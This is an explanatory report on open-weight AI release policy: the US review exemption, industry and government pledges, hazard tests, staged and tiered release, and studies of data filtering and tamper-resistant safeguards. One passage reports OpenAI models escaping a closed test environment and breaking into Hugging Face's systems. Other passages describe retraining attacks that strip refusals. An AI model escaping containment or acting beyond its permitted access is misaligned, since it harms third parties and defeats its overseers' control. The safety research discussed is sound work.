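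If the definition covers only closed models, an open-weight developer may have no way to volunteer. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Some feared the omission would hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others thought it could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer regulatory obstacles.

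It is also unclear what happens when a company first offers a model as a closed service and publishes the weights six months later. The government may have examined the model before the first launch, but if its reviewers assumed that the developer could monitor accounts and suspend attackers, they would have assessed a different risk from the one that open weights pose.

The exemption is hard to justify from how the review works, because thirty days of early access would be at least as useful for an open-weight model as for a closed one, since the developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release. A better argument is that the government may learn little from an open model if it has already seen a stronger closed one months earlier. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the top American ones. However, the earlier closed model reached users with its provider's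 safeguards in place.

Commercial interests may also have played a part. In July 2026 Nvidia published an open letter defending open-weight AI, with backing from Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* describes it as a warning against "premature restrictions". *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the White House briefing. The letter and the meeting show that companies with influence in Washington wanted officials to be careful, but they don't show why officials left open models out.

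### Which open-weight models are exempt?

Reports differ on whether the exemption covers all open-weight models or only American ones. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, refers to open-weight models "made by US companies". Dahlkamp and colleagues mention no such limit, and they include Chinese developers when describing the open models that have drawn so much interest. Mitchell also mentions no limit by nationality. Nolan reads the exclusion as covering the releases that worry Washington most, which come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

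The exemption therefore most likely covers all open-weight models. Hess may mention American companies only because the framework targets them. Dahlkamp and colleagues say it focuses on the leading products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The difference matters less than it seems, because the review depends on developers handing over unreleased models. If the exemption covered only American models, DeepSeek could in theory give the US government its next model for a month before publishing it, but nobody expects it to. Under either version, American officials first see a Chinese open-weight model when it is published. They can then download it and test it for as long as they like, but attackers can download it at the same time.

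The exemption may not last. Mitchell reports that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering whether to extend the review to open-weight models, and her sources said the framework would change as the technology develops. Extending the review would mainly affect American developers such as Nvidia and Meta. The government could then warn hospitals and utilities before an American model's weights became public, but the change would do nothing about a Chinese model with similar abilities.

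Other parts of the June order apply whichever model an attacker uses. Trump told agencies to improve their cyber defences and set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Someone who attacks a utility with a downloaded model can go to prison under existing law, although investigators would have to find them without usage logs from the developer.

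### What the White House Accord asks of Meta and Nvidia

At least three of the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 have published model weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Meta released the Llama models, and Mitchell calls Nvidia a top American developer of open-weight models.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the accord's four points. Companies should have strong internal controls that track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether the models behave as intended, and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should manage those controls, and an external auditor should verify that they work. An independent board committee should oversee the team, read the auditor's reports, and make sure the company deals with the risks they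 identify.

None of these points, as Deutscher describes them, concerns the decision to publish weights. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the document's other title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and also reports no term on open release. The signatories say generally that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which does not address what other people do with the technology after a company gives it away.

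Nvidia or Meta would have much the same duties before an open release as before a closed one. The company would measure the model's abilities, and its safety team, auditor and board committee could each examine the results. These reviews could be useful. An auditor might notice that the company had tested the model only with its filters running, and a board committee could ask why the company was about to publish the weights without those filters.

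The terms are harder to apply after an open release. The controls that should "ensure models do not hack" can work on machines the company runs, but an honest auditor would have to report that Meta cannot stop a downloaded copy of Llama from attacking someone.

The emphasis on internal controls is probably a response to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Duball describes the attack as the event that started the latest push for safety. OpenAI held the models itself, so the obvious remedy was better control inside companies. A criminal who retrains an open-weight model is a different problem, and for misuse of that kind Trump pointed to law enforcement. He told reporters that when people use frontier models for harm, "we are going to nab them", and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA.

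Assessments of the Accord vary with what people wanted from it. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord "a start".

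The companies may yet agree on something more specific, since their representatives are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. A standard for open releases would be a natural subject for these meetings, though three of the six companies had just signed a letter against premature restrictions. The administration has also set deadlines for the existing terms. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that companies should have safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027.

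### Shutdown promises and open weights

Two pledges from late 2026 contain promises that are awkward for open-weight developers. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French group CeSIA objected that the call has no effective means of enforcement. Mistral can switch off a model that it hosts but not a copy on a customer's server, and many customers choose its open-weight models so that no supplier can switch them off. For these models, a shutdown promise could mean at most that the developer gives operators tools to stop their own copies.

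The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which governments issued on the same day, opens with a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Supporters of open weights could cite the last phrase, but a cheap closed chatbot would also satisfy it.

In December, companies including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them. LaCasse reports that the signatories promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Safety "by design" suits an open release fairly well, because the developer does that work before anyone downloads the model, but keeping humans in control is up to whoever runs the copy. LaCasse adds that it is unclear how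 binding the principles are.

### The pledges side by side

China's clause is the only one in the table that expressly requires safety measures for an open release, but it lets the company choose the measures. The American review gives the government a larger role than any of the others does, but it exempts open-weight models.

| Pledge | Date | Words on open release | Who sets the measure | What check follows |
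|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July and September 2023 | None on when to publish; companies protect "unreleased" weights | The company | The company's own public report on significant releases in scope |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | None; companies promise not to "develop or deploy" above their risk thresholds | The company, with government input "as appropriate" | A published safety framework and public updates |
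| China's AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | "Adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" | The company | CAICT collects details of companies' practices but does not rule on releases |
| US pre-release review | Presented August 2026 | Open-weight models exempt, according to press reports | For closed models, the government sets the capability threshold | Up to 30 days of government access to closed models; none for open-weight models |
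| White House Accord | September 2026 | None in press accounts of its four points | The company; shared standards may follow | An outside auditor and a board committee examine the company's controls |

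## What safety measures can a pledge require before the weights are published?

A pledge could replace the words "appropriate safety measures" with a list of specific measures. Developers and government testers already do most of these, such as testing how well a model can hack and providing an address for reporting faults. The cheap measures are mostly easy for an outsider to check, but those that reveal the most about a model's dangers cost far more, and outsiders usually have to take part of the result on trust.

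### Tests for dangerous abilities

A hazard evaluation measures how much a model could help someone do serious harm. The developer collects a set of tasks, runs the model on them, and compares its scores with those of other models or human experts.

Hacking is the easiest hazard to measure, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models 70 short tasks. A data analyst who knows little about security could do the easiest, while the hardest usually need someone with ten years' experience. The institute also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The ranges have no defenders, and models aren't penalized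 for setting off alarms. A model that gets through one could probably attack a small, badly protected business, but its success is weak evidence that it could break into a bank's systems.

Biological hazards are harder to test because developers can't let volunteers try to make a pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, describes one such test. Biologists wrote up laboratory procedures that they had carried out themselves and that weren't available online, then introduced mistakes for the model to diagnose. Twelve experts took the same test for comparison. A model that does well has some of the practical knowledge that an amateur lacks. OpenAI puts biological and chemical dangers in one category, but the tests in this study are about biology, so a pledge would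 have to list chemical weapons separately to get evidence on them.

Once the weights are public, anyone can download the model and repeat the public tests. But biological question sets mostly stay private, partly because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers, so outsiders can see a model's score but not the questions.

An evaluation can also miss an ability that the model has. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones ten times. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 on average but completed the whole attack in one attempt. A developer that ran the test only once would most likely have seen the model fail, and could have truthfully reported that result. A pledge should therefore require companies to publish the number of attempts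 along with the scores.

### OpenAI's test of an altered model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone else modified it. Developers of other open-weight models had reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues object that these figures apply only to the released version, which a determined attacker would change.

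OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build an equally good one from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible, once in biology and once in hacking. They then compared the original and altered versions with three open-weight rivals, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its safety framework. A model reaches High in biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

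The altered model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it now answered questions it had previously refused. But it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, by one point, and it remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, ran further tests and found that it performed about as well as o3.

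The extra training made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Neither version got through OpenAI's simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High threshold, according to the *gpt-oss* model card. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings "contributed to" the decision to publish the weights.

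Outsiders can read enough about the study's setup and findings to judge it, but not enough to copy the alterations. OpenAI kept the altered weights private and showed a draft of the study to outside reviewers, including METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) states that it examined the method and did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights, so OpenAI made the release decision alone.

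The researchers concede that they may have missed the worst case, since their training data was small and they gave the model only basic tools. Their result also reflects only the tools and training methods OpenAI had in 2025, and an attacker who downloads gpt-oss in 2027 will get the same weights but can use better tools and methods.

Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported a test like this before release. One reason is presumably the cost, which a start-up with three safety staff could not afford. Another problem for a pledge is that researchers have no standard way to measure the strength of an attack. Some count training steps, and others count computing time or effort. If a pledge required only "a test on an altered copy", Redpine, the less careful of the two hypothetical companies, could comply with an afternoon's work. The pledge would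 need to state how much money and skill the imagined attacker has. It could also require the test only for the most capable models, or let a public institute do the testing for smaller companies.

### Marginal risk as a release test

To decide from test scores whether to publish a model's weights, a developer needs a release threshold, similar to those in the Seoul commitments, above which it will keep the weights private. OpenAI's "High" capability level is one example. Outsiders can check whether a developer has kept to its threshold only if the developer publishes it and describes it precisely enough.

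Thresholds of this kind measure absolute risk, which is how much harm the model could do. Developers of open models often rely instead on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. By the same reasoning, a library adds little danger by buying a chemistry textbook that every bookshop in town already sells.

Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do so little after publication. They found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version was generally the most capable open model they tested, but only by a little. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. They had altered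 only their own model, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was. Outsiders can repeat much of this comparison because the other models are public too.

Whether a release adds new abilities depends heavily on what counts as already available. If closed models count, hardly any open release does, because open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and got as far on simulated networks as a closed model almost seven months older. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimates that its V4 model is three to six months behind closed models on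 reasoning.

But when an open model catches up with closed ones, people can use the same ability without a provider's safeguards, and often for less money. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with a closed model. A marginal risk test that compares only the models' skill would miss this.

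UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to protect their systems using the best closed models. The estimate of the gap covers only hacking, and the institute considers the evidence from simulated networks weaker because it used few of them. The estimate also uses only closed models released up to February 2026. UK AISI saw an unusually large jump in capability in the closed models of April 2026, and the estimate does not show how quickly open models will match it.

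### The objection that small steps add up

If every company measures its release against the models already available, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. A company publishes one that scores 43 and explains, correctly, that the three-point difference is within the margin of error. A rival compares its model with that one and publishes at 46. After ten such releases the score is 70, even though each company told the truth about its marginal risk and nobody decided that 70 was acceptable.

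Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk, so that a series of small increases can't bring open models to a high or critical level unnoticed. In the example, a ceiling of 60 would have stopped the series after the sixth release. OpenAI applied both tests to gpt-oss by checking the altered model against the High level and against its rivals.

A ceiling works only if companies share it. If Greywater promises not to publish models that score above 60 and Redpine publishes one that scores 65, Greywater's restraint protects almost nobody. Greywater could ask for an exception when a rival has gone first, but then the least careful company would set the limit for everyone. A second model can also add risk, because it may be easier to run or retrain. A pledge should probably set a common ceiling, with no exception for what others have already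 released, and judge models below it by how much risk they add to those already public.

Companies do not yet share a common risk threshold. Özcan and colleagues write that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that DeepSeek's openly available R1 outscored it on general benchmarks a few weeks later. Those benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may well have been less dangerous, but without a common threshold or test, outsiders had no good way to find out.

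### Hosted access first, weights later

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later, or never if problems appear. Casper and colleagues see this as a chance to look for unexpected uses and improve the safeguards while the developer can still withhold the weights. The developer can also let early customers fine-tune the hosted model and watch what they do with it. Casper and colleagues think the developer would normally leave this fine-tuning service unrestricted, to observe realistic misuse before publishing the weights.

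A staged release produces logs, a list of incidents and a decision about whether to continue. Outsiders can check the dates easily, but they need a published summary to learn what the developer found. The main weakness of a staged release is that it can miss patient attackers, because someone who plans to misuse the weights has no reason to reveal this on a monitored service a month before the download becomes available.

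Moonshot AI followed this order when it launched Kimi K3. It opened its hosted service on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for release by 27 July, a short interval of at most eleven days. UK AISI and CAISI tested the hosted model during that time and published their results on 23 July. They found, among other things, that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The institutes ran only a selection of their tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and called the results preliminary. Moonshot could in principle have used the results to reconsider releasing the weights, but none of the Chinese or American pledges would have required it to wait for them.

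Developers could also keep one part of a model on their own servers and let users download the rest. Casper and colleagues find that this makes the model slower, because the two parts have to communicate constantly, and that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part.

### The tiered scheme in *Beyond the Binary*

Özcan and colleagues propose a scheme in which the form of release depends on the results of testing. It has several steps.

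1. The developer tests the model against specific threats, using methods that AI safety institutes work out with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure.
2. The developer compares the results with safety thresholds, which the institutes would also develop.
3. If the model stays below the thresholds, the developer publishes the weights for everyone. Özcan and colleagues expect this to remain appropriate for most models.
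4. If the model exceeds a threshold but has a clear scientific benefit, only researchers with verified credentials may download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already grant access this way.
5. Other researchers can use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment without receiving the weights.
6. If no form of release is safe enough, the developer does not release the model.

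The scheme sets no thresholds itself, and Kimi K3 shows how much the outcome depends on where they are set. In the first step, the testers find that Kimi K3 completes The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. They also run 41 tests of whether a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's software into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieves full control, while the best closed models do so in about 20 of the tests.

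If the threshold for hacking is completing the simulated network in at least half of all attempts, Kimi K3 is well below it, and Moonshot publishes the weights if the model also passes the biology tests. If the threshold is a single completed attack, the same model exceeds it and moves to the fourth step. Access to it has a clear scientific benefit, since few outside researchers can otherwise examine the internals of such a capable model. Universities with good security could download it, and other researchers would work in the sandbox. A hospital that wanted to run Kimi K3 privately would get no access, although it poses no threat. Under either threshold, the scheme would require biological and chemical tests before an open release, because UK AISI and CAISI tested only hacking.

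Moonshot planned an open release from the start. Companies can ignore the scheme, although governments could impose similar tiers by law.

Restricted downloads are the weakest part of the scheme, because if one approved researcher leaks the files, the result is an open release. Özcan and colleagues accept that the access programmes need continuing money and supervision. They also accept that some future models may fit none of the open tiers, which would leave most of the world without access, and they regard this as a natural result of careful risk management.

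### Documents and tools that accompany the weights

Developers can carry out the remaining measures quickly, and most produce something outsiders can inspect on the day of release.

| Measure | What the developer provides | What an outsider can inspect | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A description of abilities, limits and test results | Whether the results are there, and whether they hold up in a repeat test | The developer chooses what to include |
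| Licence with use limits | A list of forbidden uses | The wording | Criminals ignore it, and the developer may never learn of a breach |
| Gated download | A check on who receives the files | The admission rules | Anyone who passes the check can share the files |
| Filter model | A second model that flags harmful requests and replies | How often it makes mistakes | Users can leave it switched off |
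| Fault contact | An address, and ideally a deadline for replies | Whether anyone answers, and any public list of faults | A correction doesn't reach existing copies |

Filters are more useful than the table may suggest, because operators such as a school setting up a homework assistant have good reason to switch one on. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight filter models. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language, and the filter checks each text against it and outputs an explanation of its decision. TechInformed reports that the smaller version runs on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. It also reports OpenAI's warning that filters trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard may take too much computing time for constant use. According to Casper and colleagues, Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have also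 released filter models.

Developers release open models under different kinds of licence. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache, a standard software licence that mainly concerns copying and redistribution, while Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. If a pledge required licences to limit how models are used, companies would have to give up the standard licences, which many businesses prefer because their lawyers already know them. They would lose that advantage in exchange for limits that restrain only people who were already inclined to obey.

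A contact for reporting faults costs almost nothing, but it works well only if someone who finds a way to switch off a model's refusals knows that the company will not sue them for looking. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers do not consistently promise this, and that some put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith testing. They also note that many open developers take part in programmes that invite outsiders to find flaws. A pledge could require each signatory to name a contact, promise not to take action against good-faith testers, and publish a list of confirmed faults so that operators can protect their own copies.

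A pledge risks specifying only these low-effort measures, since companies can agree to them easily. Redpine could complete the whole table in a week without finding out whether its model can attack a water company.

### What developers published with recent models

Casper and colleagues examined the documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, looking for five kinds of safeguard specific to open models. Six of the ten at least briefly mentioned selecting training data for safety. Alibaba gave this a few sentences for Qwen3, and Nvidia gave it a paragraph for Nemotron-Nano. Only the gpt-oss documents reported tests of an altered copy of the model, and none of the ten mentioned staged release. The documents for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards. Casper and colleagues caution that a company may use a safeguard without reporting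 it. Their survey also leaves out ordinary safety measures, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests.

DeepSeek signed the Chinese pledge, which includes promises on testing and disclosure, but the table of contents of its detailed 2026 report on V4 has no heading for safety or dangerous abilities. The sections listed cover the model's design, training and computing infrastructure, and its performance in Chinese writing, search, office work and programming. DeepSeek may have tested for hazards and kept the results private, but UK AISI provides more public information about how well V4-Pro can hack.

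The model card *Kimi K3*, by Moonshot AI, compares the model with its rivals on more than forty tests of reasoning, programming, office work and vision. None of them is a safety evaluation, and the only contact listed is a general support address. One of Moonshot's programming tests includes some cybersecurity tasks, and a footnote reports how often the American models declined a task or handed it to a fallback. Claude Fable 5 did so in 14 of 80 cases, but the card gives no such figure for Kimi K3.

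CAICT's complaint that other companies lack information about the open models they build on also applies to Kimi K3. Nvidia's own card for the model has standard fields for the size of the training data and how the developer, Moonshot, collected and labelled it. Nvidia marked them "Undisclosed" and explained that Moonshot's card did not contain the details.

Meta published much more about risk for Muse Spark, but it kept that model's weights private. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta states that the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold before mitigations. Meta then applied several layers of protection, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in every category, and released the model on that basis. Its report on the first version, the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, also explains how Meta decided to launch the model and how it protects the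 weights from theft. By contrast, Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta for publishing the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

In August 2026 Meta released a smaller open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg wrote an accompanying essay, and Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) quotes his call for "removing the hurdles" that American open-source models face.

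A careful risk assessment would be one requirement before release. Meta could not simply reuse the assessment for version 1.1 if some of the protections that lowered the risk from "high" run on its own servers, because people who download version 1.2 would not get those protections.

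## Which safeguards still work once anyone can change the weights?

Many of the safety measures a signatory could list stop working once someone downloads the model. The most durable protection researchers have found is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, but this only makes misuse slower and more expensive.

### Filters, account checks and refusals

Safeguards that a provider runs are not included when someone downloads the model's weights. The developer can publish filters separately, but users can leave them off. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) still describes such filters as useful. They can prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated users, and save work for companies that build products on the model.

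Trained refusals stay in the weights when a model is copied, but further training can remove them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, reports one explanation: safety training often suppresses an ability without deleting it.

People also weaken refusals by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did so while adapting a model, and standard tests often failed to detect the change. Suppose a travel company retrains an open model on its booking conversations. It checks whether answers about train times have improved, but has no particular reason to check whether the model has become more willing to help someone forge a passport. The model's original developer could at least use the model card to tell such companies to repeat the safety tests.

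### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes an enormous amount of text. If a developer successfully filters a dangerous subject out of that text, an attacker who gets past the model's refusals can extract little information about it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well such filtering withstands tampering. They trained several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b.

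The filter targeted biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The stricter version dropped every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training collection. In the final phase of training, a milder version used a small model to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the share dropped in that phase from about 9% to 5%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

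To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Each question had four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, so that the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability on tests unrelated to biology.

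The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 adjustments to the weights (called steps) and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). This was more than ten times as much retraining as the best defences added after pretraining had withstood. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid those added defences but had no effect on the filtered models, so a business that adapts a filtered model for ordinary work is unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

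Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models were originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount, and that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can almost certainly run many more. Their own retraining took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

They think good text may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless documents and questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and a collection on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle this is. If it is a serious one, filtering should work best for subjects where useful text is scarce and takes expertise to judge, as in parts of biology, and less well for subjects that people discuss widely on programming forums.

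UK AISI's researchers rate training data selection and audits that give outsiders full access to the model as the two most important techniques for open-weight models. UK AISI calls these ratings best guesses. It also helped run the *Deep Ignorance* study, so its high rating of data selection is not independent support for the study's result.

### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions based on summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well. An attacker could get a similar effect by connecting the model to a search engine.

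Circuit breaking, a defence that developers add after pretraining, disrupts the model's internal processing of chosen subjects. It made the models much worse at using the summaries. But no defence in the study, alone or combined with filtering, still worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text.

How much this weakness matters depends on who is searching. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right paper with a search tool can also read it without the model, so the model may add little. But a novice may not know which paper to look for or what to do with it. A model trained on the subject could make up for that, while a filtered one might search as badly as the novice. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. If filtered models search badly, filtering would remain valuable even when the model has internet access.

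Filtering also seems to work for dangerous knowledge but not for bad behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to insult someone or go along with a bad request. A developer could therefore use filtering against biological weapons, as China's TC260 suggests, but it would do little about romance scams. It is also hard to apply to hacking, because the knowledge used to attack systems overlaps with the knowledge used to defend them.

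Even for scientific knowledge, filtering training data has had mixed results. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers found one filter ineffective on gpt-oss, and that filtering has not produced durable safeguards for some narrower scientific topics. Developers often don't report in their model cards how much text they removed, which makes it hard to tell why one filter worked and another failed. Outsiders therefore learn very little from a signatory that reports only that it "filtered the training data".

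A newer study, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), offers some hope that filtering will work on larger models. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the filtered model used about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered model needed to reach the same level in medicine. When they removed whole documents, the factor was about 30. Both factors rose with the size of the model.

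In the same study, after refusal training, models that had never seen the medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models did. This result addresses the objection to filtering that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it.

The results on tampering are less encouraging. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, a kind of training that tries to erase knowledge the model already has. Restoring normal medical ability in their largest models took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues, who had also filtered whole documents, found that this resisted tampering more than ten times better than the defences they compared it with. The studies differ in subject, model size and the defences compared, so both can be right,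 but a pledge could not assume that filtering makes any model ten times harder to tamper with. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less retraining in proportion to their original training, and both studies used models far smaller than the ones that cause most concern.

### Training a safeguard to survive changes

Filtering is of little use once a developer has finished pretraining. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make an existing model's safeguards harder to remove. The developer simulates attacks on the model during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks are less effective.

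Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed an early method of this kind, called TAR. In simplified form, the training looks for weights *w* that make this sum as small as possible:

a × average of H(attack(w)) + b × L(w)

Here attack(w) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and H measures how unsafe the attacked model is, averaged over many attacks. L measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost. The developer chooses the numbers a and b, which set how much each part counts.

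Suppose one version of a model has an H of 0.9 after attacks and an L of 0.1, while a second version has an H of 0.3 and an L of 0.4. If a and b are both 1, the sums are 1.0 and 0.7, so the second, safer version scores better because its sum is lower. If the developer cares more about ability and sets b to 3, the sums become 1.2 and 1.5, and the first version scores better even though attackers can easily misuse it. The developer can't leave out the second part of the formula, because a model with random weights would then get an excellent score for being impossible to misuse, even though it would be useless.

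Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, including many that TAR's training had not simulated. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of retraining, whereas earlier safeguards had failed after a handful. They assumed an attacker with a limited budget, because an attacker who could spend a large share of the model's original training cost could build a model with no safeguards.

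Later tests have mostly weakened such claims. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best last for only several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted retraining poorly and made the model less fluent.

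*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, to nine kinds of tampering, and tuned each attack to each model. It scored the tampered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, because a model that complies but has lost its skills is little help to a criminal.

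Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack. The version with TAR did somewhat better than the same model without it, with a worst score 0.12 lower. But it got only about 18% on the general ability test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. None reliably withstood the attacks while preserving the model's abilities. TAR helped slightly on one model and made no difference on the other two. In early experiments, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to alter as the small ones. All these experiments concerned refusals, so they are not evidence against filtering.

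These results are compatible with the 2024 experiments. TAR may well have withstood the attacks in that study, but someone who downloads a model can see how it behaves and keep adjusting the attack until it works, and the developer can't change the defence after release.

### The hacking safeguards on Kimi K3

Tamper resistance matters only if the model has a safeguard to begin with. When UK AISI and CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, even without retraining.

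Kimi K3 scored 32% on the 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome, against 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which in June had been the best open-weight model for hacking. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, the average step reached was 11 for GLM-5.2, 17 for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

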